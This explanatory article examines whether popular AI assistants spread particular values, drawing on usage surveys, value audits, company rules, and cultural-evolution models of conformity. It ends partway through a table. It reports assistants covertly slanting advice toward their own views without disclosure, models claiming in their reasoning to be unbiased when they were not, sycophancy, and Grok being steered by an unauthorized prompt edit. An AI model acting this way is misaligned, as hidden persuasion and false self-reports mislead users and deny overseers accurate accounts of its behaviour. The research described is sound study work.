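# Whether widely used AI assistants spread particular values

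## What does it mean for an AI assistant to spread values?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. More than a billion people consult them, mostly on practical matters but occasionally on how to live. A handful of companies build the most widely used ones. Researchers have begun to ask whether assistants change what their users care about, and whether people who consult the same few assistants come to care about the same things.

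Suppose a woman is offered a better job in a city five hours from her partner, who cannot move, and she asks an assistant whether to accept. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with that company's assistant, includes similar questions among its examples, such as whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. One reply might list the higher salary, the chance of promotion, the skills she would gain and the regret she might feel if she stayed. Another might ask how her partner feels about it, how often the two could travel, and who would look after her father if he fell ill. Neither reply recommends anything, and everything in both may be true. But she will probably weigh the considerations she is given, and the first reply gives her almost none beyond her own advancement.

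Every reply has to leave some considerations out, since a list of everything relevant would never end. One lopsided reply means little, because the user may have opened by describing the salary and the assistant followed her lead. The selection matters more when it favours the same considerations across thousands of conversations with users who began with different concerns. Such a consistent tendency would be part of the assistant's default values, the values it expresses when no one has instructed it to favour any.

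### Beliefs, attitudes, moral judgments and values

The conversation could change her beliefs, attitudes, moral judgments or value priorities, which are easy to confuse. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that most long-distance relationships fail. An attitude is her evaluation of a particular object, such as this employer or a law on remote work. A moral judgment is a verdict that an act is right or wrong, such as that it would be wrong to leave while her partner is ill. Her value priorities are the relative importance she gives to general goals such as achievement, security or care for others, whatever she is deciding. If the assistant corrects her estimate of rents in the new city and she turns the job down as a result, it has changed her decision by changing a belief, without changing her values.

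The most widely used account of value priorities comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 proposed ten basic values that people in very different societies recognise. Schwartz arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values go well together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, because acting on one usually gets in the way of the other. The ten fall into four higher-order groups:

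- Openness to change covers self-direction and stimulation, that is, independence and novelty.
- Conservation, on the opposite side, covers security, conformity and tradition. (It has nothing to do with protecting nature.)
- Self-enhancement covers achievement and power.
- Self-transcendence, opposite self-enhancement, covers benevolence, which is care for the people close to one, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

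Hedonism, the tenth value, sits on the border between openness and self-enhancement. The job offer involves a conflict between achievement and benevolence, which are almost opposite each other on the circle. In this tradition's questionnaires, respondents rate how much they resemble a described person, such as someone to whom being very successful is important. Researchers then usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings, because some people rate everything highly. The resulting scores show how a respondent prioritizes the values relative to one another, so one value can rise only if others fall.

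Values usually change more slowly than attitudes. An attitude has a specific object, and news about that object can overturn it. The woman may go off the employer the day she reads about its layoffs, but no comparable news bears on how much achievement matters in general. People also form their priorities early, among family and friends who keep reinforcing them, and changing a single priority would unsettle the many attitudes and habits it supports. There are exceptions, since some people hold one view on abortion for life, and emigration or parenthood can reorder a person's priorities within a few years. Still, an experiment in which an attitude moves after ten minutes of conversation is weak evidence that a value moved with it. The first reply to the woman may only have kept achievement at the front of her mind for an afternoon. Finding that one conversation leaves values unchanged is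 also weak evidence of what five years of daily use would do.

### Assistants as a source of culture

The field of cultural evolution studies how values pass from person to person, using Darwin's outline of variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that people in any population hold different cultural variants, which are alternative beliefs, practices or values that they can learn from one another. For example, some couples believe that careers come first, and others that partners should never live apart. Transmission happens when children, friends and colleagues pick up these variants by watching and listening. Selection happens when more people adopt one variant than another, so that it becomes more common. Researchers in the field use the term "cultural model" for the person or other source from whom someone learns a variant.

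*Machine culture*, a 2023 article by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, argues that intelligent machines, chatbots included, can shape culture and now alter all three processes of cultural evolution (variation, transmission and selection). Its best-documented case comes from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that human players found bizarre. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after that match. Players copied some of the program's strategies and also found moves that resembled neither the old human game nor the machine's. So a machine can change how a whole field of experts works within a few years. But Go players could see that the strange moves won games, and there is no comparable test for value judgments such as how much a career should count against a relationship.

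The article's main example of transmission is the language model, the kind of system inside an assistant. Companies train it on an enormous body of human writing, and people then learn from it much as they learn from a teacher, by asking questions and follow-ups that a book cannot answer. Selection runs in both directions, since machines filter what people see, while human raters reward some answers during training and customers choose some products over others. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI on these grounds as "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture". Most of this is still a research programme, and Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of possible effects "tentative conjectures". They describe two opposite futures. In one, market forces leave a few monolithic models dominant and cultural diversity shrinks. In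 the other, which they name after the Tower of Babel, assistants adapt so closely to each user's outlook that people lose a shared picture of the world.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. It objects to thinking of the models as agents at all. A market price compresses many facts about supply and demand into one number and loses most of the detail, and a large model does something similar to written culture. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

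Farrell and colleagues also ask whether the result will be homogenization or fragmentation, and they suggest how homogenization could happen. Training makes a model work well on average, so it is most accurate in situations that are common in its data and least accurate in rare ones. For example, a couple whose parents expect a say in where they live might get advice that fits couples who decide alone. Farrell and colleagues do not think this is inevitable. Developers could build many models that encode different perspectives and have them debate each other. Institutions also tempered the effects of earlier technologies, as editors and libel law did for print.

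Part of their case is now dated. They wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling them up would not change this, but by September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was offering agents that take on ongoing responsibilities. Still, something can spread values without being an agent, as printed sermons do. The two descriptions differ more in what they imply an investigator should study. If an assistant is a medium, an investigator would need to study the texts, raters and owners that shape it. If it is also a cultural model, the investigator would also need to study whether users treat it as they treat a person whose example they follow. The two descriptions can both be true. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) draws on both papers and treats AI as both reflecting culture and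 changing it.

### How many people, and how few providers

The largest published audience for an AI assistant is 1.2 billion weekly users, reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of distinct people may be lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, whose method can count a person twice if they have two accounts, or if they visit without logging in and later clear their browser's cookies. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts that way. The audience extends well beyond the United States. More than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). In the same data, people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

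US surveys give different figures for how many adults use AI assistants. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% used chatbots daily in February 2026 and 51% did not use them at all. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% had used a language model in the week before their May poll. Growth can hardly explain the gap, since their figure took more than a year to rise from 52%. Differences in wording and sampling probably explain more of it. A fair reading is that roughly half to two-thirds of American adults use AI assistants.

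Use of AI assistants is concentrated, though estimates of how much vary. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81% of all sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10%. That count leaves out Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot, and it gives heavy users more weight than light ones. Three months earlier, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had put ChatGPT's share below half and reported gains for Google's Gemini. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026) attributed that figure to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The two figures should not be read as a fall and a recovery, because market share depends on what is counted and which services are included.

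Personal advice is only a small part of what people use AI assistants for. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, about 639,000 in all, and classed roughly 6% of these as requests for guidance on what the user personally should do. Of those requests, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money. For ChatGPT, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, which is still nearly 50 million messages a day.

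Surveys of people show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support and 13% use them for news. Among adults under 30, the share using them for emotional support is twice as high (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). In a British poll by the Social Market Foundation, more than half of those who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice thought it more helpful than their friends or family (Christian Daily International, *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 2026). Those respondents had chosen to ask AI, so we can't infer from the poll what everyone else would think.

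Values could also spread through requests other than those for advice. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT most for practical guidance, writing and information-seeking. Summarizing a news story or redrafting a letter to a landlord also involves choosing which considerations to include. None of these figures shows that anyone's mind changed. Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether users changed their minds or whom they would have asked instead. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated, but this is a poor measure of influence, which may work best when nobody notices it.

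### Four claims, and how to measure them

The worry that AI assistants spread values combines four claims. The first is that assistants influence their users. The second is that they push users in a common direction, which is called a directional shift. The third is that users converge, so their positions become less varied. The fourth is that the change persists. In the extreme case, called lock-in, one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the next.

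If five people rate, from 0 to 10, how far a career should outweigh living near a partner, the standard deviation in the table measures how much their ratings differ. It is roughly the typical distance between a rating and the average, and exactly the square root of the average squared distance.

| Situation | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone consults an assistant | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 |
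| The assistant flatters each user's existing leaning | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Everyone moves up by one point | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Everyone moves halfway towards 7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7.5 | 6 | 1 |
| A year after they stop using it | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2 |

Flattery influences four of the five people but doesn't change the average. When everyone moves up a point, the result is a directional shift, but the five still differ from one another as much as before. Moving everyone halfway towards 7 produces both a directional shift and convergence, and the change in the last row undoes the convergence. If everyone moves halfway towards 5, they converge without a directional shift.

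Studies use different scales, so researchers often express changes in standard deviations. If the average rating moves from 5 to 6 and the standard deviation is 2, the effect is 0.5. If ratings follow the usual bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the middle of the original group to above 69% of it. An effect of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, moves the same person above 58%. Small effects can still matter in a large population. A shift of 0.1 in one direction turns a 50–50 split of opinion into about 54–46.

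To show that the assistant caused a change, researchers need a randomized comparison. People who confide in chatbots already differ from people who do not. For example, they are younger, so unusual values in a survey of them might only reflect their age. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to discuss the topic with an assistant and others to discuss something unrelated or have no conversation. The two groups then differ beforehand only by chance, so a later difference between their averages estimates the conversation's effect. Averages can hide the flattery described in the table's second row, so a test for convergence must also compare how widely values vary within each group. People in the comparison group also live and work with users of assistants and read what they write. If users pass a value on to everyone around them, both groups change, and the difference between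 them understates the change.

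## Which values do assistants express, and who decides them?

Researchers audit an assistant's default values by giving it the same questions or tasks many times, without telling it which values to favour, and comparing its answers with those of people or other assistants. The best-known audit used ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which cover representative samples of people in more than a hundred countries. People's answers to these questions, about subjects such as abortion, respect for authority and trust in other people, are used to place each country on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality.

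Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put these questions to OpenAI's GPT models, and later updated the work to cover five, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. All five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland and farthest from Jordan. When the researchers told it to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 units on the map to 0.36. The equivalent instruction for Finland, though, moved it farther from Finland, and few people asking for advice would think to add such an instruction.

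Those models are now outdated, but newer ones lean the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models the same ten questions. Two refused to answer too many of them to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all in the self-expression half.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice given by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Imagined users in ten countries presented ten dilemmas, such as arranged marriage and a career that conflicts with parents' wishes. Two other language models scored each reply from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country, with the largest gap in Nigeria. The advice leaned most toward the individual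 on arranged marriage and on women's careers after marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the assistants were more deferential than the survey answers.

The comparison is rough because it uses a national average on a question about divorce to represent opinion on arranged marriage. Japan's survey answers were the most individualist of the ten countries, but the advice there was more group-minded than the survey. Jeripity Venkata blames outdated stereotypes in the training text. A simpler possibility is that the advice hardly varied from country to country. It would then overstate individualism most where the survey scores are lowest and understate it where they are highest.

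Assistants also express values in tasks where nobody asks for an opinion. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compares how six models and 100 Americans completed 30 such tasks. Three-quarters of the people paid 11% more to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market instead of a chain store, but most of the models rarely did. When calculating a restaurant bill with a tip, GPT-3.5 regularly tipped less than 10%, while people tipped nearly 20%. All six models differed from the people on 21 of the 30 tasks. The models date from 2024 or earlier and their exact preferences have probably changed, but a user who asks for the total of a bill still has little reason to notice that the assistant chose the tip.

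In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers to practical questions shifted with their preferences for morally good outcomes, for the company that built them and for some hobbies over others. On rough numerical estimates, Claude models wrote in their reasoning that they were unbiased when they were not, whereas Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, explained how their values biased the answer.

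### Do survey answers predict advice?

The main objection to these audits is that a model has no settled answer to a survey question. Nguyen and Ahmad, whose own results show the Western lean, tested this by measuring how much each model's answers changed between repeated runs and rewordings. In 42% of the cases they could measure, this variation was larger than the differences between models. That figure is on the high side, because they added the variation from runs to the variation from rewordings, which overstates the total. A friendlier or more combative instruction moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Tao and colleagues had themselves warned that a model's survey answers might not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

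Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing But Not Doing* that models' answers to a values questionnaire poorly predict which values they favor when choosing advice. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses to each, every one expressing a different Schwartz value. Ten models chose among the responses and also filled in a Schwartz questionnaire. On the questionnaire, the models put self-direction, universalism and benevolence first and ranked power, achievement and tradition low. The correlation between these scores and their choices of response was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. For the 47 people who did both tasks, the correlation was slightly higher, at about 0.4.

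The first reply is that noise makes it hard to say whether one model is closer to Finland or to New Zealand, but it does not explain why every model that could answer fell in the same half of the map. The general lean is therefore much better established than any single model's position. The second reply is to measure the advice directly, as *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) did with six current models and 220 questions that have no correct answer, from student debt to wedding etiquette. Each model first had to pick a side. Then, in a fresh conversation, a user who leaned one way asked it for help thinking the question through.

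Replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's pick, and 16% of the time when the user leaned towards it. So a model's answer to a question predicts the slant of its advice on that question, even if a general questionnaire predicts little. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned that it had a view. All six models could argue either side at full strength when asked. Companies usually test for even-handedness this way, so a model can pass the test and still slant its advice. The table's last two columns cover all the subjects together.

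| Model | Usual response on public policy | Replies that criticize the user's side | Share of those that disclose the model's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gives no verdict | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | Pushes its own view | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Follows the user | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Follows the user | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Gives no verdict | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | Follows the user | 13% | 6% |

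The models held back most on politics. All six pushed their own views more than four times harder on moral dilemmas than on public policy. Pradhan and colleagues found no standard test for bias in moral advice like the ones companies run for political bias. Their own test is limited because it used one English template for each kind of request, relied on other language models for scoring, and included only imagined users who declared a leaning, which real users often don't.

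### A preference for what already exists

Chatbots can also favor the status quo, a default that has little to do with left and right, or with East and West. Suppose a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports this example from an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo. They wrote 24 policy dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and put each version to six chatbots twice, once as a new policy and once as an existing one.

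The chatbots backed existing policies about 70% of the time and new ones about 34%. If they had weighed only the trade-off, the two figures would have been the same. The chatbots gave similar answers, with differences between them accounting for only 6.2% of the variation. Everyday advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of the bias, and the researchers call a similar pattern in car-buying advice tentative.

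In a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, chatbots favoured the status quo even more than people did. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse the recommendation.

Some of this caution may be reasonable, because an existing policy has usually survived objections that a new one has not yet faced, and repealing it takes time and money. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), several status-quo effects were small once the question made clear that the default was random and that switching was free. That fits the idea that models treat an existing policy as evidence that somebody had a reason for it, though the wording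 was the only such evidence in the Waterloo dilemmas. A preference for existing arrangements supports a liberal law in one country and a conservative law in another, so it could slow change within countries without making them more alike.

### Do rival assistants agree with one another?

Assistants from different companies seem to favour the same values on everyday dilemmas. Huang and colleagues counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each Schwartz value. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while between pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. If the assistants favoured different values, their effects on society might partly cancel out.

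The contrast is less dramatic than it looks. Each person answered only about a hundred questions, while most of the models answered tens of thousands, so chance alone would make the people look more varied. The average of the people's choices also matched the average of the models' at 0.99, so the models chose much as an average person would. But individual people differ from that average. Someone who asks three assistants may hear the same mixture of values each time, whereas three friends would probably give three different ones.

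In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each gave the same moral verdict as the majority of human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases, but their mix of moral grounds for those verdicts differed from people's. A user who reads an assistant's explanation could therefore pick up an unfamiliar reason for something they already believed.

Assistants agree less when they face hard choices. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve models to put one value above another, and model families differed systematically in the values they chose. Assistants also differ clearly on politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked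 a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with whoever was asking. Gemma, a Google model, took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and it did not simply agree with them. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems each kept the same position regardless of who was asking.

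Competing assistants differ most visibly in how they handle political questions, and much less in the ordinary values behind their personal advice. They may also share some policy priorities. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided social budgets for Spain and Germany, and their allocations followed a common pattern in both countries.

Other research compares wording and ideas instead of values. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two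 answers to the same request will resemble each other. Even answers that expressed different ideas passed the original paper's threshold for high similarity 20% to 32% of the time. The original paper's answers passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80% compared it to a river. Neither team collected answers from people, who may also favor that metaphor.

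Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, did have something to compare with. They asked 27 systems about 155 topics, each in 200 different ways, and measured the variety of factual claims in each system's answers. Variety had grown over three years in most families of models, which counts against the idea that assistants inevitably become more uniform. But web search results were still 18.7% more varied than the answers of the best system, GPT-5. (University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives this as GPT-5 being 18.7% less varied than search, but it works out at about 16% less.)

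The search figure comes from up to 40 web pages per topic. Few people read that many, so it reflects the range available more than what any one person sees. Choosing which claims to include can favour a particular value, although a claim about the Berlin Wall is not itself a value. For five of eight countries, the systems' claims about local topics matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. All the questions were in English, so a user who writes in another language might get a different selection of claims.

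### Where default values come from

Values first enter through the training text. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes 2021 tests of a version of GPT-3 whose behaviour OpenAI had not yet done much to shape. More than 93% of its training text was in English. When asked to summarize Australia's firearms policy, the model described it as a threat to liberty, and it turned a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. Its summaries of United Nations documents kept more of the original values. The researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, so these examples show that training text can carry values into a model, but not how often it did.

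The values an assistant expresses also depend on the language of the question. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, both gave more weight to relationships and group harmony in Chinese than in English. Since an American and a Chinese model changed in the same way, the training text in each language is a more likely cause than the company's nationality. These changes don't necessarily reflect the values of the people who speak the language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the political positions models treat as neutral shift with the language of the prompt, but the shifts did not reliably match speakers' answers to the World Values Survey, and no language produced the same political leaning on every topic.

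As Timoneda explains, a model that has learned only from its initial training text tends to continue a question with another question, so companies train it further on examples of good answers. In the classic method, people then rank several answers to the same request, and the company adjusts the model to produce the kind that rank highly. Somebody has to decide whether a good answer about divorce is frank, gentle or neutral. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

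Written rules guide the raters and, increasingly, the models that do the rating in their place. After training, a company can add a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and filters that block or change some answers. Companies disclose only part of this, so outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a particular answer.

It is hard to say who is responsible for an assistant's defaults. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* traces the budget pattern that models share to their training text, which gives far more attention to housing and youth unemployment than to pensions and health spending. Pradhan and colleagues stress the companies' later training, because the models could all argue either side but behaved very differently when they gave advice. Both accounts could be right if shared text produces the similarities between models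 and later training produces the differences. But competing companies may also train on the output of one another's models and use similar methods, so the similarities are only weak evidence that the text caused them.

### What the companies' rules say about influence

Two of the largest developers publish their rules. In the constitution it released for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, to offer balanced perspectives and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The company reasons that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also wants Claude to avoid homogenizing people's views. On divisive political questions, Claude should not normally volunteer an opinion, though it may acknowledge having one and decline to share it. Anthropic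 adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told assistants not to try to change anyone's mind. In 2025 it replaced this rule with the aim of seeking the truth together with the user, and barred the assistant from steering the user to serve its own agenda. Under the new rules, steering can include selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics. The assistant should describe the significant views on a contested question fairly, but it need not pretend to be neutral about slavery or genocide.

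Both companies forbid covert persuasion, but Anthropic is more concerned about an assistant saying too much about its opinions, while OpenAI also treats silence as a possible bias. The audits found departures from both sets of rules. More than half of Claude Sonnet 5's critical replies did not disclose that the model had a view, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's test. GPT tended to agree with each user about abortion, which does not push an agenda but is not an objective account of the question either.

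The rules also leave gaps that training has to fill. In the stress tests with 300,000 scenarios, some principles contradicted each other and others were too vague to separate a good answer from a bad one. The models broke the written rules 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most. A rule against promoting opinions also doesn't determine which considerations an assistant should mention when a user asks about a job in another city.

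### Deliberate steering

Sometimes a person deliberately changes the views an assistant expresses. In May 2025 Grok began answering unrelated posts on the social network X, including one about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and add checks. Two months later, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler in public posts.

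These episodes show how quickly one edit can reach every user. The edits were so clumsy that people noticed within hours, but a subtler change could last much longer. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version still accommodated conservative users on abortion but no longer accommodated liberal ones. A test of the model's average position would have missed this. Whether xAI intended the change is unknown.

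Governments set rules too. China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. To meet a related technical standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of one set of test questions and no more than 5% of another, so a developer cannot pass by making it avoid politics altogether. These rules seem to affect political answers more than everyday values, since the Chinese models in Huang and colleagues' study handled Reddit users' dilemmas just as the American ones did.

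The United States has used federal purchasing to influence AI models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology that distorts answers. It does not cover what companies sell to the public, and a developer can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. The order is much narrower than China's rules, but it still makes the government a judge of what counts as neutral. It also gives companies a reason to adjust the model everybody uses if they would rather not maintain a separate one for federal customers.

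A government that controls its own press can influence a foreign company's AI model without any access to the company, which may not know it has happened. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found text from China's state-coordinated media in a large public collection of training data. When they trained a model further on such text, its answers about China's government became more favourable. Commercial models also described that government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries where the press is less free. The comparison between languages is weaker evidence than the training experiment, because languages differ in many ways besides propaganda.

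## What happens when people who copy the majority consult the same assistant?

Suppose a newcomer to a town has to choose between two restaurants, one with 20 guests and one with 10. If she picks a guest at random and copies that person's choice, she will choose the fuller restaurant two times out of three. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) opens with a similar choice and represents people who give extra weight to the majority by raising each count to a power. With a power of 2, she would choose the fuller restaurant four times out of five. Her copying is then conformist, meaning that she adopts the more common option with a probability greater than its share. Conformist copying of values can protect a community from an assistant's default values or speed their spread, depending partly on how many people already hold them.

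### How a majority becomes everyone

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the standard rule for conformist transmission in 1985. Two variants from the job example are A, that careers come first, and B, that partners should never live apart. In each round, everyone learns afresh by looking at three people picked at random. If all three agree, the learner adopts their view. If two hold A and one holds B, someone who copied one of them at random would adopt A with probability 2/3. A conformist adopts A with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of conformity, from 0 (no extra weight on the majority) to 1 (always siding with it). If only one of the three holds A, a conformist adopts it with probability 1/3 − D/3.

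*Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, works out what this does to a whole population. It multiplies each probability by the chance of meeting that combination of people and adds up the results. If x is the share of people who hold A now, the share in the next round is

x′ = x + D·x(1−x)(2x−1)

The factor 2x−1 is positive when A has a majority and negative when A has a minority, so the majority view gains. The factor x(1−x) shrinks to zero as people come to agree. With D = 0, a view held by 60% of people stays at 60%. With D = 0.4 it rises to 61.9% in the next round, and with D = 1 it rises to 64.8%. If D is above 0, the majority view eventually spreads to everyone, though this takes longer when D is small.

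An exact 50–50 split would persist, but chance soon upsets it in a real population. When the tutorial's simulations start from an even split, some runs end with everyone holding A and others with nobody holding it. The average across runs stays near 50% even after every simulated society has become uniform.

### Why neighbouring cultures stay different

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, used this rule to explain why neighbouring cultures remain distinct even though people marry and move between them. They imagine two groups with different ideas about how large a bride price should be. In each generation, 95% of people learn from their own group and 5% from the other. Without conformity, the difference between the groups shrinks by 10% per generation and halves within seven generations. Henrich and Boyd give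 the loss as 5% per generation, but it is twice that because each group learns from the other.

Conformity counteracts the mixing because a newcomer's view is rare in the group they join, and people adopt rare views less often than their share would suggest. With D = 0.4 and the same 5% of learning across the boundary, people become more alike within each group, but the groups can stay different indefinitely, one at about 83% A and the other at about 17%.

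This protection has limits. If D were only 0.2 in the same example, the two groups would gradually merge. *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* (Denton, Ram and colleagues, 2020) found that conformity does not always maintain differences between groups connected by migration.

Other forces could also keep groups different from one another. Henrich and Boyd accept that people punish those who break some norms, and that some practices are hard to abandon. European shipbuilders, for example, could not easily adopt Chinese hulls, because their skills and suppliers had developed around a different design. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* goes further and predicts that norm reinforcement is what sustains cultural variation. If so, a user might find an assistant's advice about moving away persuasive but still stay because of what her family would say.

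Henrich and Boyd also asked why people would have evolved to conform. Where people have already discarded many bad options, the common option is more likely to be good than one chosen at random. The psychologist John Tooby had objected that strong conformity would preserve old habits after conditions changed. But in Henrich and Boyd's simulations, conformity still evolved to about 80% of its maximum strength when the environment had a 40% chance of changing each generation. The simulations show that conformity would have been useful under many conditions, but they don't show that people actually conform.

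### Adding an assistant that always gives the same answer

The next calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that a fraction m of all learning events go to an assistant that always expresses A, and that the learner always adopts its answer. The remaining events follow the conformist rule, so

x′ = (1−m)[x + D·x(1−x)(2x−1)] + m

If nobody holds A at first and nobody copies the majority, the group holding B shrinks by the fraction m every round, so A eventually replaces B for any m above 0.

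With conformity, A has to grow while it is still a minority view that people tend to neglect. It stops growing if the assistant's push exactly balances the pull of the majority. Setting x′ equal to x shows that, short of everyone holding A, this happens where

m/(1−m) = D·x(1−2x)

The right-hand side is largest when x is 1/4, where it equals D/8. If m/(1−m) is greater than D/8, the two sides are never equal and A spreads to everyone. If m/(1−m) is less than D/8, A stops spreading before it reaches a quarter of the population. When D = 0.4, the threshold value of m is about 4.8%.

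The table also covers anticonformists, who favour whichever view is rarer. They have a negative D.

| How people copy one another | Share of learning from the assistant (m) | Where A ends up | Rounds until half hold A |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (D = 0) | 3% | Everyone | 23 |
| In proportion (D = 0) | 5% | Everyone | 14 |
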